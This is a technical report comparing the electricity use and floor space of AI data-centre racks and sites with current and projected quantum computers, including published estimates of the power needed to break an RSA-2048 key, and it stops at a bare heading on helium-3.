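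The newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also has 72 GPUs but needs far more power. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* specifies cooling for 227 kW per rack. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists a rack 1.2 metres long, 0.6 metres wide and 2.3 metres high, which covers 0.72 square metres of floor. At 227 kW, that is about 315 kW per square metre. GIGABYTE's rack has a power bar rated for 5,000 amperes at 54 volts, or 270 kW, which is consistent with a 227 kW load.

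This density applies only to the floor under the rack. The coolant pumps can stand in a separate cabinet in the same row, and people need aisles to reach the equipment. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* therefore plans power by the row, with 1.2 megawatts (MW) for one row of GB200 racks, an earlier Blackwell model.

Racks cover very little of an AI data centre's floor. Stargate Abilene has 824 MW of IT power, of which about 720 MW goes to servers if Epoch AI's usual allowance for other IT equipment applies. If each rack drew 120 kW and was as large as GIGABYTE's, the site would have about 6,000 racks covering 4,300 square metres, little more than 1% of the main buildings' footprint.

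### Three power figures for one GPU

Even for a single product, the makers' figures differ because they cover different equipment. NVIDIA lists a speed of 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic for each Rubin GPU, which makes it equivalent to 8.8 H100s. A full Vera Rubin rack is equivalent to about 637. The power behind each GPU then depends on whose design figure is used:

| Design figure | What it covers | Watts per GPU | Watts per H100-equivalent |
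|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA: 40,000 GPUs in 100 MW | A large AI site | 2,500 | 283 |
| Supermicro: 227 kW for 72 GPUs | Cooling for one rack | 3,150 | 357 |
| Supermicro: 5 MW for 1,152 GPUs | The power envelope for 16 racks | 4,340 | 491 |

Supermicro's figure for 16 racks is higher than its figure for one because the racks account for only 3.6 MW of the 5 MW, leaving room for other equipment. NVIDIA's figure is the lowest even though it covers a whole site. It assumes that the site follows NVIDIA's DSX design and uses a feature called MaxLPS. A buyer planning a site with NVIDIA's figure would order 74% more GPUs for the same power than one using Supermicro's 5 MW unit. All three are design figures, not measurements of what a Vera Rubin rack draws under a real workload.

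### Watts per H100-equivalent at New Carlisle and Colossus 2

Operating sites provide a check on efficiency, provided that the power and the computing capacity come from the same date. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of November 2026 give the following results:

- New Carlisle, which runs Amazon's Trainium2 chips: 1,037 MW ÷ 818,000 H100-equivalents ≈ 1,270 watts each.
- Colossus 2, which runs Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips: 1,246 MW ÷ 1,475,000 H100-equivalents ≈ 845 watts each.

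Using power and capacity figures from different dates would distort the result. In early November, Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Dividing that by the capacity from the end of the month would give 640 watts, about a quarter too low.

New Carlisle needs 50% more power than Colossus 2 for the same computing speed, and earlier figures for the two sites show why. In October 2025, New Carlisle had about 500,000 Trainium2 chips and 398 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI put its capacity at 300,000 H100-equivalents. Each chip therefore accounted for about 800 watts and did 60% of the work of an H100. The first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 Nvidia processors, 239 MW and 280,000 H100-equivalents, or 2,170 watts and 2.5 H100-equivalents per processor. The Nvidia processor used 2.7 times as much power as the Trainium2 chip but did more than four times as much arithmetic.

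Most of this gap comes from the chips' generation rather than their designer. Epoch AI's projections for the Trainium3 buildings at New Carlisle imply about 950 watts per H100-equivalent, much closer to the figure for Colossus 2. Older Nvidia hardware was also less efficient. Epoch AI gave Colossus 1 a power capacity of 280 MW in 2025, when the site held between 200,000 and 280,000 H100-equivalents. That is 1,000 to 1,400 watts each, though the 280 MW may include cooling. GPU speed is rising faster than power per GPU, and a Vera Rubin rack would need about 360 watts per H100-equivalent, based on Supermicro's cooling figure.

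At most sites, Epoch AI infers the computing capacity from the power, so the ratio between them only reflects the efficiency it assumed for the chips. A Google campus would therefore be a poor example. For one that opened in early 2026, Epoch AI assumes a mixture of two generations of Google's TPU chips. Colossus 2 is a better example because its owner disclosed the types and numbers of chips, whereas Amazon's chip count for New Carlisle covers only the first buildings.

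### A 20-qubit computer at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre

The best-documented quantum installation for this comparison is at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Garching, near Munich. *First Practical Experiences Integrating Quantum Computers with HPC Resources* (Mansfield, Echavarria and colleagues, 2025) describes how the centre installed a 20-qubit superconducting computer. Staff of the centre and of IQM, a company that makes quantum computers, wrote the paper, so it is a first-hand account and not an independent test.

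The machine is 126 centimetres wide, 453 centimetres long and 290 centimetres tall, and covers 5.7 square metres. It is about the size of a row of supercomputer cabinets. Its most visible part is a white cylinder, the cryostat, which keeps the QPU cold. A standard cabinet beside it contains the electronics that send microwave signals to the qubits and receive the signals that return, plus a small ordinary computer that controls the system. Other equipment pumps helium through the cryostat and supplies compressed air to the valves.

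Mansfield and colleagues count three uses of power: the electronics and helium system, the air conditioning that removes heat from the electronics, and the cooling water for the cryogenic equipment. The total peaks at 30 kW while the quantum computer cools down, so ordinary running draws no more than that. The peak is about 5.3 kW per square metre of floor area, a sixtieth of the density of a Vera Rubin rack. Mansfield and colleagues compare the quantum computer with a Cray EX4000 supercomputer cabinet, which can draw about 140 kW, so a supercomputing centre already has enough electricity for such a machine.

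For a quantum computer, cooling is harder to provide than power. The cryostat's manufacturer recommends water between 15 and 25°C, because the compressors and pumps were designed for research laboratories. Many supercomputer racks accept water at up to 45°C, which is also the inlet temperature NVIDIA gives for Vera Rubin. Water that warm can often release its heat to the outside air without a chiller, but water at 15°C needs one in summer. A kilowatt of heat from the quantum computer can therefore cost more to remove than a kilowatt from an AI rack.

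The control electronics have no liquid cooling, so their heat goes into the room. Small changes in room temperature shift the timing of the microwave signals in the cables, which upsets the machine's calibration. Mansfield and colleagues found it best to keep the temperature within 1°C over 24 hours, which the centre managed.

### Where a quantum computer can stand

Vibration and stray magnetic fields can destroy the information in the qubits. They can also act through the wiring. A superconducting machine has dozens to hundreds of thin cables, which generate small electrical signals when they shake. Mansfield and colleagues list passing trains, air-conditioning chillers and loud Finnish death metal among the sources of noise observed in practice.

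The centre proposed three rooms, and the manufacturer's engineers measured the conditions in them. The temperature and humidity tests lasted at least 25 hours, to cover a full day in the life of the building. A room had to meet these limits:

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Constant magnetic field | Below 100 microtesla in each direction |
| Alternating magnetic field, 5 to 1,000 hertz | Below 1 microtesla, peak to peak |
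| Floor vibration, 1 to 200 hertz | Below 400 micrometres per second |
| Sound | Below 80 decibels |
| Temperature | Within 1°C of a set point between 20 and 25°C, over 12 hours |
| Humidity | 25% to 60%, without condensation |

Most of these limits are moderate. The vibration limit is equivalent to the international standard for office floors, and the limit on the constant magnetic field is about twice the strength of the Earth's. Tram lines, underground railways and motorways can still cause too much vibration. The machine should be at least 100 metres from mobile-phone masts and radio transmitters, and at least 2 metres from fluorescent lights. A quiet room away from the street is therefore a better location than the middle of a hall full of pumps and fans.

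The cryostat weighs about 750 kilograms, and a floor that supports 1,000 kilograms per square metre is strong enough to hold it. The route from the loading dock was a tighter constraint than weight, since every door, corridor and lift had to be at least 90 centimetres wide. Unlike a supercomputer rack, which arrives largely assembled, the quantum computer came in wooden crates. Installing such a machine takes days or weeks, partly because the installers have to test hundreds of microwave lines.

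The machine needs very little network capacity. If each run of a program takes 300 microseconds and the result for each qubit takes up 8 bits, 20 qubits produce 533 kilobits per second. An ordinary one-gigabit network connection can carry almost 2,000 times as much. The rate grows in proportion to the number of qubits, so 150 qubits would produce only 4 megabits per second. These figures cover only final results, and an error-corrected computer would also have to process a constant stream of syndromes, the measurements used to detect errors.

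### Power figures for other machines

Comparable figures for other quantum computers are scarce. Olivier Ezratty, a quantum engineer quoted by Physics Today, says most vendors do not openly share their power consumption. Edward Parker of the research organisation RAND found in 2023 that the technical literature dealt more with the number of qubits than with the energy and money needed to run them. The available figures cover different parts of the machines, and several come from models.

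Microsoft's current design for a complete quantum computer fits in a standard server rack and draws about 30 kW, mostly for refrigeration, according to *Quantum computing is coming to a data center near you* (Snow, 2026). Zulfi Alam, who heads the company's quantum work, says the cold part is about the size of a soda can. These figures are the company's description of its own design, not measurements by a computing centre that runs one.

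IBM has installed quantum computers at research institutes. One stands beside the Fugaku supercomputer at RIKEN in Japan, and the two machines share the work of simulating molecules. Power use is hard to estimate even for installed machines, however, as a calculation by Niu and colleagues shows. They modelled the energy used by two simulations on IBM's Eagle r3 processors by counting the elementary operations, or gates, and multiplying by 0.18 joules, a published value for the energy of a two-qubit gate, including cooling. For one simulation, this came to 2,662 megajoules in 16 minutes and 31 seconds, an average of 2.7 MW.

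That is more than 100 times the 10 to 25 kW that the same paper gives for a superconducting machine's refrigerator, and the control electronics can't account for the difference. The simulation involved about 15 million gates per second, so a machine drawing 25 kW would use less than 2 thousandths of a joule per gate. The cooling energy per gate depends on how many gates share the cooling, so a value from a slow machine can't simply be applied to a faster one. For a superconducting computer, 10 to 25 kW is the better guide to power use.

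Niu and colleagues cite about 15 joules for a two-qubit gate in a trapped-ion machine, again including cooling. This is about 80 times the value for superconducting qubits, but it does not mean that a trapped-ion machine draws 80 times the power. As with superconducting qubits, a reliable estimate of power also requires the number of gates per second.

*Energetics of Rydberg-atom Quantum Computation* (Alves, Pezzutto and Omar, 2026) models the energy used in an earlier neutral-atom experiment with caesium. Lasers trap the atoms, cool them to less than 5 millionths of a degree above absolute zero, and put them in their starting state. The model covers these steps and the computation, but not all the equipment that keeps the laboratory running, so its total is lower than an electricity meter for the room would show.

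Silicon spin qubits also need a cryostat. *Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that it would draw 5 to 10 kW. This is lower than the estimate for superconducting machines, but it comes from a theoretical study and covers only the cryostat.

### Why the power barely changes when a program starts

Alves and colleagues divide a quantum computer's energy use into four parts. The *baseline* keeps the machine ready to run, *preparation* puts the qubits in their starting state, *computation* applies the gates, and *measurement* reads out the result. In a superconducting machine the baseline is by far the largest part, because the refrigerator has to keep the QPU cold whether or not a program is running. A gate is a brief microwave pulse, and the QPU can tolerate only a tiny amount of heat from it.

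In the study of spin qubits, a superconducting coil provides the steady magnetic field that the qubits need. Setting up the field takes at most about a thousandth of a joule, and the field then lasts without further power as long as the coil stays cold. A cryostat that draws 5 kW uses that much energy every 0.2 microseconds.

Neutral-atom machines have a large baseline power use because their trapping lasers must stay on from the preparation of the atoms to the final measurement, or the atoms escape. The power for the traps also grows with the number of atoms, whereas a cryostat can hold more qubits without drawing more power until it runs out of space or cooling capacity.

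The power draw of an AI rack rises and falls with its workload, so an operator saves electricity whenever GPUs are idle. A superconducting quantum computer uses almost as much power idle as it does calculating, because its refrigerator keeps running. If the operator switched the refrigerator off, the machine would warm up and have to be cooled again, and the machine at Garching uses the most power during cooldown.

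The energy used per result depends on how busy the quantum computer is. A machine that draws a constant 25 kW uses 600 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, which is 0.6 kWh per problem if it solves 1,000 problems that day and 60 kWh per problem if it solves ten. Time spent on calibration also adds to the energy used per result. The properties of the qubits drift, so the machine needs regular adjustment between users' programs.

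### Chip, cabinet and room

The table below compares the hardware at each boundary. The density for Microsoft's design is calculated on the assumption that its rack covers the same floor area as GIGABYTE's.

| Boundary | Hardware | Power | Floor area | kW per m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Rubin GPU with its share of the rack | 3.2 kW | part of a rack | not applicable |
| Chip | Superconducting QPU | at most about 30 microwatts of heat, the refrigerator's limit | inside the cryostat | not applicable |
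| Cabinet | Vera Rubin NVL72, 72 GPUs | 227 kW | 0.72 m² | 315 |
| Cabinet | Microsoft's quantum design | about 30 kW | one standard rack | about 42 |
| Room | Computer at Garching, 20 qubits | 30 kW at peak | 5.7 m² | 5.3 |
| Building | Main buildings at Stargate Abilene | 824 MW of IT power | 360,000 m² | 2.3 |

An AI rack has a high power density because its chips use most of the electricity. Packing more GPUs into a cabinet increases both its computing power and its heat output. In the quantum computer, nearly all the power goes to equipment around the chip, so a smaller QPU would hardly reduce the whole machine's size or power use.

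Qubits take up very little space. In a neutral-atom computer, two atoms can interact strongly only if they are within several micrometres of each other. A grid with a spacing of 5 micrometres would hold 40,000 atoms per square millimetre. The 6,100-atom array that Turyshev describes would cover about 0.15 square millimetres at that spacing. The vacuum chamber, lasers and optical equipment that hold and control the atoms are far larger.

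The machine at Garching has 3.5 qubits per square metre of floor and a peak power of 1,500 watts per qubit. Snow reports that a machine with a couple of thousand qubits needs about 30 kW in total, or about 15 watts per qubit. The two figures are compatible because one refrigerator can serve many qubits. Watts per qubit is therefore a poor predictor of the power of larger machines, because it falls as a cryostat fills up, then stops falling when the builders have to add another. Each superconducting qubit also needs its own cables and control channels, which take up space long before the chip runs out of room.

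In the last column of the table, the quantum computer appears denser than the buildings at Abilene, but its 5.7 square metres cover only the machine itself, while the buildings include aisles, corridors and rooms for electrical equipment. At Abilene's density, 30 kW of AI hardware would take up about 13 square metres of building. At the same power, the Garching quantum computer would probably need a similar amount of space once people had room to walk around it. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 30 kW would run about 35 H100-equivalents, not counting the power needed for cooling.

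### Google's Sycamore and the energy of one task

The 53-qubit processor in Turyshev's review is Google's Sycamore. In 2019, Google compared Sycamore's energy use with a supercomputer's on the same sampling task. Alves and colleagues recount that the estimate for Sycamore was several orders of magnitude lower, and that its power use did not depend on the length of the circuit.

This result depended heavily on the estimate for the supercomputer, as a rough calculation shows. At 25 kW, the upper end of the range for a superconducting machine's refrigerator, Sycamore would have used 1.4 kWh in its 200-second run. Epoch AI gives the power capacity of the Summit supercomputer as 13 MW. Running Summit at that power for the 10,000 years that Google originally estimated would take about 1,100 terawatt-hours, roughly 800 billion times as much energy as Sycamore.

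The later classical method that Turyshev describes needed 512 GPUs for 15 hours, or 7,680 GPU-hours. If each GPU drew 1 kW, including its share of the server and cooling, the run would have used 7,680 kWh, and Sycamore's energy advantage would fall from a factor of 800 billion to about 5,500. This drop comes from a much better classical method, and further improvements of that kind could remove the remaining advantage.

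The remaining factor also depends on how much of the refrigerator's energy is counted towards the task. The 1.4 kWh covers only the 200 seconds of sampling. If the machine ran no other task that day, its 25 kW draw would total 600 kWh, and the advantage would shrink to a factor of 13. The GPUs could start other work after 15 hours, while the refrigerator would keep running.

For the 127-qubit simulation of magnets, classical hardware uses less time and energy than the quantum computer. In many cases a consumer GPU or ordinary processor was enough, and these typically draw a few hundred watts, far less than a dilution refrigerator.

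A quantum computer could also save energy without saving time. Alves and colleagues compared a model of a neutral-atom machine with two supercomputers on the Fourier transform, a standard operation that breaks a signal into its frequencies. Above a certain problem size, the modelled quantum machine used less energy even where the supercomputers were faster. However, they modelled a machine that makes no errors, so the comparison leaves out the energy that error correction would use.

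## Engineering estimates: power and space for error-corrected quantum computers

No error-corrected quantum computer of useful size exists yet, so engineers can only estimate how much power and space one would need. A top-down estimate multiplies the average power per qubit of existing machines by the number of qubits a useful machine would have. A bottom-up estimate adds up the power of the components in a particular design. For a million physical qubits, the best-known top-down estimate implies about 6 megawatts (MW), while a bottom-up study from October 2026 gives about 0.1 MW.

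Many of these estimates use breaking one 2048-bit RSA key as a benchmark. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, which a quantum computer could do with Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for using this task to compare designs. No known classical method can factor such a number in a reasonable time, and anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. The calculation also requires billions of logical operations without an error, which is impossible without large-scale error correction.

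### RAND's estimate from existing machines

The best-known top-down estimate comes from a RAND working paper without formal peer review. Parker and Vermeer (2023), in *Estimating the Energy Requirements to Operate a Cryptanalytically Relevant Quantum Computer*, split the energy for one key into three factors:

Energy = running time × number of physical qubits × average power per qubit

The last factor covers all the power the machine draws, including for cooling and control. The product of the first two factors is the *spacetime volume*, measured in qubit-days. Published estimates of this volume for factoring RSA-2048 fell from 2.6 trillion qubit-days in 2009 to about 6 million in Gidney and Ekerå (2019), *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits*. Almost all of the drop came from better algorithms and system design, since the studies made similar assumptions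 about the hardware.

Parker and Vermeer found no published estimate of the power per qubit, so they derived one for superconducting machines:

1. Google's Sycamore computer drew about 26 kilowatts (kW) in 2019. The refrigerator's compressor used about 10 kW, the chilled water 10 to 13 kW, and the electronics 3 kW.
2. IBM planned to fit up to 4,158 qubits into each refrigerator of its next system.
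3. A refrigerator that draws 26 kW and holds 4,158 qubits uses 6.25 watts per qubit.

At that rate, Gidney and Ekerå's 20 million qubits would draw 125 MW, about a tenth of the IT power of Colossus 2. A run of 7.1 hours would use 890 megawatt-hours (MWh) and cost $64,000 at 2022 American industrial electricity prices. The machine would need about 4,810 refrigerators, connected by quantum links that nobody has yet developed at that scale.

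The result depends heavily on the second step. The largest superconducting processor in March 2023 had 433 qubits in one refrigerator. If a refrigerator could hold no more than that, the average would be 60 watts per qubit and the whole machine would draw 1.2 gigawatts (GW). IBM was developing refrigerators for up to a million qubits, which would presumably use far less power per qubit, but Parker and Vermeer could not estimate how much power one would draw.

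The RAND estimate for the electronics is also optimistic. Sycamore's electronics drew 3 kW for 53 qubits, or about 57 watts per qubit. The RAND calculation keeps the total at 26 kW for a refrigerator with 78 times as many qubits, which leaves less than 1 watt of electronics per qubit. At Sycamore's rate, the electronics alone for 20 million qubits would draw 1.1 GW. Parker and Vermeer support the constant total by citing a machine from the company D-Wave that has more than 5,000 superconducting qubits and draws 25 kW. However, this machine is an annealer, a specialised device that can't run Shor's algorithm, so it is weak evidence about the electronics of a general-purpose quantum computer.

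The estimate also leaves out the classical computing needed for decoding. Parker and Vermeer cite a study in which a few million qubits need a classical computer that performs about a thousand trillion operations per second. They also exclude the cost of building the machine and of its helium. Designing an efficient circuit for Shor's algorithm might take 1,000 MWh of classical computing, which is more than the estimated energy for breaking one key, but it would only have to be done once.

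### Fewer qubits and longer runs

Two years after the RAND paper, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) estimated that a machine with fewer than a million physical qubits could break the key in less than a week. Gidney had helped develop the earlier 20-million-qubit design, and he kept its 2019 hardware assumptions: an error rate of 0.1% per operation, one round of error correction per microsecond, and links only between neighbouring qubits.

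Most of the saving comes from doing the arithmetic differently. Earlier designs stored numbers as long as the key, and Gidney and Ekerå's design needed slightly more than three logical qubits per bit of the key. Gidney builds on a method by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, in which the computer works with remainders after division by thousands of small primes. Each remainder is short (22 bits in one of Gidney's examples), and the computer adds up only the leading digits of the result. This reduces the requirement to slightly more than half a logical qubit per bit of the key.

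The original version of this method needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates (basic three-qubit logic operations), compared with 3 billion in the 2019 design. Gidney reduced the 2 trillion by a factor of more than 100. He also stored idle logical qubits more densely and set aside less space for preparing the "magic" states that some logical operations consume. His machine is slower than the 2019 design because it performs more Toffoli gates and has fewer areas that prepare magic states.

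At RAND's 6.25 watts per qubit, a million qubits would draw 6.25 MW, a twentieth of the original 125 MW. Running for a full week would use 1,050 MWh, compared with 890 MWh before. Gidney gives both the million qubits and the week as upper limits, so the true energy would be lower. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) puts the running time of his design at five days, which gives at most 750 MWh. The newer machine would need a much smaller grid connection, but the electricity for each key would cost about as much as before.

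Studies published in 2026 reduce the number of qubits further. The table applies RAND's 6.25 watts to several designs:

| Design | Physical qubits | Running time | Power (MW) | Energy per key (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface code, 2019 | 20 million | 7.1 hours | 125 | 890 |
| Surface code, 2025 | under 1 million | under 7 days | under 6.3 | under 1,050 |
| LDPC codes, February 2026 | 100,000 | 30 days | 0.63 | 450 |
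| LDPC codes, February 2026 | 139,000 | 7 days | 0.87 | 146 |
| LDPC codes, February 2026 | 400,000 | 1 day | 2.5 | 60 |
| LDPC codes, February 2026 | 1 million | 8 hours | 6.3 | 50 |
| Cat qubits, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.14 | 11 |
| Cat qubits, October 2026 | 610,530 | 1.25 hours | 3.8 | 5 |

The four designs from February come from *The Pinnacle Architecture*, which replaces the surface code with quantum LDPC codes. These encode many logical qubits together in one block, so each needs fewer physical qubits. The 100,000-qubit machine needs a tenth of the power of the million-qubit machine but uses nine times the energy, because it runs for a month. This departs from a rule of thumb, cited by Parker and Vermeer, that trading qubits for time leaves the spacetime volume, and therefore the energy, roughly constant. An operator with a limited power supply would choose the small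 machine, but breaking many keys would take less electricity on the large one.

The last two designs use *cat qubits*, superconducting circuits that rarely suffer bit flips, one of the two basic kinds of error. A bit flip turns 0 into 1, while the other kind, a phase flip, changes the relation between the two parts of a superposition. Adding photons to the circuit makes bit flips exponentially rarer and increases phase flips only in proportion to the number of photons, so the error-correcting code can concentrate on phase flips. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work at Alice & Bob, a company that develops cat qubits, did not simulate bit flips. Ignoring them would require a qubit to last about 100 years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If bit flips occurred about once an hour, the machine would need an extra layer of protection and about 45,000 qubits.

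Machines built from other types of qubit could also need fewer than a million qubits. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) describes one that uses atoms. Newer codes could reduce its requirement to 100,000 qubits or fewer, but decoding them currently takes about 30 to 100 milliseconds, which would slow the computer considerably. Science News' *Just 10,000 quantum bits might crack internet encryption schemes* reports an even lower estimate for atoms. RAND's figure of 6.25 watts doesn't apply to these machines, because they use lasers instead of microwave cables in a refrigerator.

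Samuel Jaques, who charts the progress of quantum computing, cautions that the new low estimates depend on whether high-rate codes such as LDPC codes work in practice. RAND's power figure also comes from machines that use no error correction. The lower half of the table therefore shows how strongly power depends on the number of qubits, but is much weaker evidence of how much power those machines would use.

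### Estimates built up from components

The alternative is to model the cooling, wiring and electronics directly. An early attempt, *Energy use in quantum data centers* (2021), related cooling needs to the type and number of qubits, their temperature, and how circuits are divided between the cold and warm parts of the machine. According to Parker and Vermeer, it concluded that an error-corrected computer would probably use more energy for cooling than for computing. It gave no total in watts because it had no reliable estimate of the power that each qubit's electronics would need.

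Fellous-Asiani, Chai and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing resource efficiencies for scalable full-stack quantum computers*, developed a method for choosing the design that uses the least power. It has four steps:

1. List the settings an engineer can change, such as the temperature of the qubits, the strength of the filters on the control lines, and the number of physical qubits per logical qubit.
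2. Choose a measure of how well the computer must perform, and set a target for it.
3. Model how each setting affects noise in the qubits, and how noise affects performance.
4. Find the combination of settings that meets the target with the lowest power consumption.

The settings affect one another, so an engineer can't optimise them separately. Colder qubits make fewer errors and need less error correction, but cooling them takes more power. More error correction allows the qubits to run warmer, but requires more qubits and wiring. Fellous-Asiani and colleagues found cases where a larger, warmer machine with more error correction used less power than a colder one.

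Power use also depends strongly on hardware efficiency. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) contrasts RAND's 6 watts per qubit with a bottom-up estimate of 1 to 2 milliwatts, apparently from Fellous-Asiani and colleagues. In the same study, less ideal cooling or extra heat leaking in raises the total towards gigawatts. *The Threshold Theorem in Watts* (2026) likewise reports that design choices can change the power use of a large error-corrected machine by a factor of a thousand, from megawatts to gigawatts.

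A machine that uses only a few milliwatts per qubit can still be large. At 1 to 2 milliwatts each, 1 MW would correspond to between 500 million and a billion physical qubits. Fellous-Asiani and colleagues used a concatenated code, in which seven qubits encode one, seven more encode each of those, and so on. They chose it for its simple mathematics, and acknowledge that it can require many physical qubits. They also describe their hardware parameters as highly idealised and sometimes beyond the current state of the art. Their work is better evidence of which design choices affect power use than of how much power a real machine would use.

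### A million spin qubits on 100 kilowatts

*Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation*, the October 2026 study of silicon spin qubits, estimates that a more specific design with about a million physical qubits would draw roughly 100 kW in total, or 0.1 watts per qubit. Some of its authors work at Quobly, a company that develops this type of qubit.

In the bottom-up calculation, each physical qubit on the modelled chip needs three control electrodes, and each electrode needs its own high-frequency signal. A typical instrument produces eight such signals and draws 40 watts, so the three signals for each qubit take 15 watts. For a million qubits, the instruments would draw about 15 MW. That is more than twice RAND's top-down figure for the same number of qubits, even before counting cooling and decoding.

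The saving comes from a switching circuit inside the refrigerator, called a demultiplexer, which connects one incoming line to 500 electrodes in turn. It spends one nanosecond on each, and a small capacitor holds the electrode's voltage until the circuit returns to it. The shortest control pulse lasts 500 nanoseconds, just long enough to update all 500 electrodes. Sharing lines this way lengthens a round of error correction from 15 to 25 microseconds, but it cuts the instruments' power use by a factor of 500, from 15 MW to about 30 kW.

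The cryostat adds 5 to 10 kW, and most of the remaining 60 kW or so would go to decoding. The study assumes that decoding runs on ordinary server processors. A different type of decoder, such as one based on neural networks, would change the result.

The table compares the main assumptions of the two estimates:

| Assumption | RAND, 2023 | Spin-qubit study, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits per refrigerator | 4,158 | about 1 million |
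| Operating temperature | 0.01 to 0.02 kelvin | about 1 kelvin |
| Error rate per operation | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Control electronics | about 3 kW per refrigerator | one signal line for 500 electrodes |
| Decoding | left out | included |
| Power per physical qubit | 6.25 watts | about 0.1 watts |

The spin-qubit study's most doubtful assumption is that one refrigerator can hold the whole machine. Without signal sharing, the study estimates that heat from the cables would limit a refrigerator to between 20,000 and 30,000 qubits. With signal sharing, the switching circuits, other cold electronics and cables release about 700 milliwatts of heat, which is about the most the refrigerator can remove at that temperature. If the electronics released slightly more heat than expected, the machine would need a second refrigerator and a quantum link to the first, which the study does not model.

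The number of logical qubits also depends on the error rate. At 0.01%, the million qubits could provide 1,365 logical qubits with a code distance of 13, or 308 with a distance of 25. At the 0.1% that Gidney assumes, each logical qubit would need a greater distance to be as reliable, so the same hardware would provide fewer. Researchers are still studying how spin qubits perform at 1 kelvin, where the refrigerator can remove much more heat but the qubits may make more errors.

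The spin-qubit machine is slow, so it would save proportionally less energy than power. Pappalardo and colleagues count 1,433 logical qubits for breaking an RSA-2048 key, only slightly more than the 1,365 in the first configuration, but one round of error correction takes 25 times as long as in Gidney's design. If the running time increased in proportion, a job of up to one week would take up to 25 weeks. The spin-qubit machine would draw 100 kW, about a sixtieth of the power of Gidney's machine at RAND's power per qubit. It would use up to 420 MWh for the job, two-fifths of the maximum of 1,050 MWh for Gidney's machine. This comparison is rough, because the study modelled a Fourier transform instead of factoring, and its lower error rate would make some operations quicker.

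The study's decoder figures also allow a rough estimate of the decoding power that RAND left out. Before signal sharing, decoding used about 100 kW for a million qubits, or 0.1 watts per qubit, at one round every 15 microseconds. A superconducting machine that completes a round every microsecond produces data 15 times as fast. If power rose in proportion, decoding would need about 1.5 watts per qubit and would raise RAND's total by roughly a quarter, to about 155 MW. Decoding is therefore a smaller source of uncertainty than the number of qubits in each refrigerator.

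### Estimates for 4,000 logical qubits

Designs need very different numbers of physical qubits to do the same work, so comparing machines by physical qubits can mislead. Ezratty's slide presentation *the energetics challenges of FTQC* (2025) instead compares machines with 4,000 logical qubits that could each run a trillion operations. Physics Today reports that he covered six quantum computers that leading companies are developing, and that his power estimates ranged from less than 1 MW to more than 100 MW. Most were within the range of today's leading supercomputers.

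These figures did not go through peer review, and Ezratty calls them "guesstimates". He based them on official and unofficial data from the companies, which don't all count the same equipment. They cover base power, not the energy a machine would use to solve a particular problem. A slow machine at the low end could use more energy on a long calculation than a fast one that draws ten times the power.

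Ezratty's range runs from less than 250 watts to more than 25 kW per logical qubit. RAND's estimate of 125 MW is near the top, at about 20 kW for each of the roughly 6,200 logical qubits in Gidney and Ekerå's design. The spin-qubit study is near the bottom, with about 75 watts per logical qubit at distance 13 and 325 watts at distance 25. At RAND's 6.25 watts per physical qubit, a surface-code machine with 4,000 logical qubits and about a thousand physical qubits for each would draw 25 MW, well inside Ezratty's range. This agreement is only a weak check, since some of the companies may have made similar assumptions.

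Ezratty counted nine supercomputers with a peak power above 10 MW in June 2025, the largest of which drew about 40 MW. He estimated that supercomputers used roughly 4.7 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, about 0.4% of the worldwide total for computing and communications. A single AI campus with 1 GW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 would use about 5.3 terawatt-hours a year at 50% utilisation. If quantum computers remain research instruments, in numbers similar to supercomputers, they would use little electricity in total compared with AI data centres, even at tens of megawatts each.

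In a later presentation, *the energetic challenges of FTQC* (2026), Ezratty argued that cooling would not be the largest use of power in most error-corrected machines. He expects control electronics to use the most in some designs, and error detection in others. The 2021 study of cooling reached the opposite conclusion, but the spin-qubit study shows how both could be right. In its small machine without error correction, the refrigerator uses the most power. With a million qubits in one refrigerator, electronics and decoding use several times as much as the refrigerator. Cooling would still use the most power in a machine that needs a new refrigerator for every few thousand qubits, as in RAND's calculation.

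Ezratty also suggested that error-corrected quantum computers could double the energy bill of the supercomputing centres that host them. He asked more companies, including the developers of atom, ion and silicon qubits, to publish the peak power of their planned machines. *The Threshold Theorem in Watts* proposes, more specifically, that hardware researchers report how much extra power a machine draws for each tenfold reduction in its logical error rate. According to that paper, nobody in the field currently does so.

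### The Oak Ridge comment

In *Energy and physical resource impacts of quantum computing merit greater attention*, McCollum, Bhanja and colleagues (2026), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Tennessee, put the power of large superconducting machines at 1 to 10 watts per qubit. Their comment takes that range from the RAND paper and adds no new measurement or model of power per qubit, so it is not independent evidence for RAND's figure of 6.25 watts.

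McCollum and colleagues assume that a useful machine needs about a million qubits or more, which implies 1 to 10 MW for a million-qubit machine. They write that several such machines at one site could together draw tens to hundreds of megawatts. Reaching 100 MW would take 10 machines of that size if each drew 10 MW, or 100 if each drew 1 MW. The upper part of their projection therefore depends on machines with several million qubits or on many machines at one site. Even several hundred megawatts would be well below the power of the largest AI campuses.

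Water use is less certain still. The comment gives a range of 100 million to a billion litres a year for today's largest data centres, and leaves open how a quantum site would compare. It calls for engineers, economists and energy researchers to study these questions before one type of qubit dominates the market. It also notes that more efficient quantum computers could increase total consumption if lower costs lead companies to use them more.

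### Helium-3

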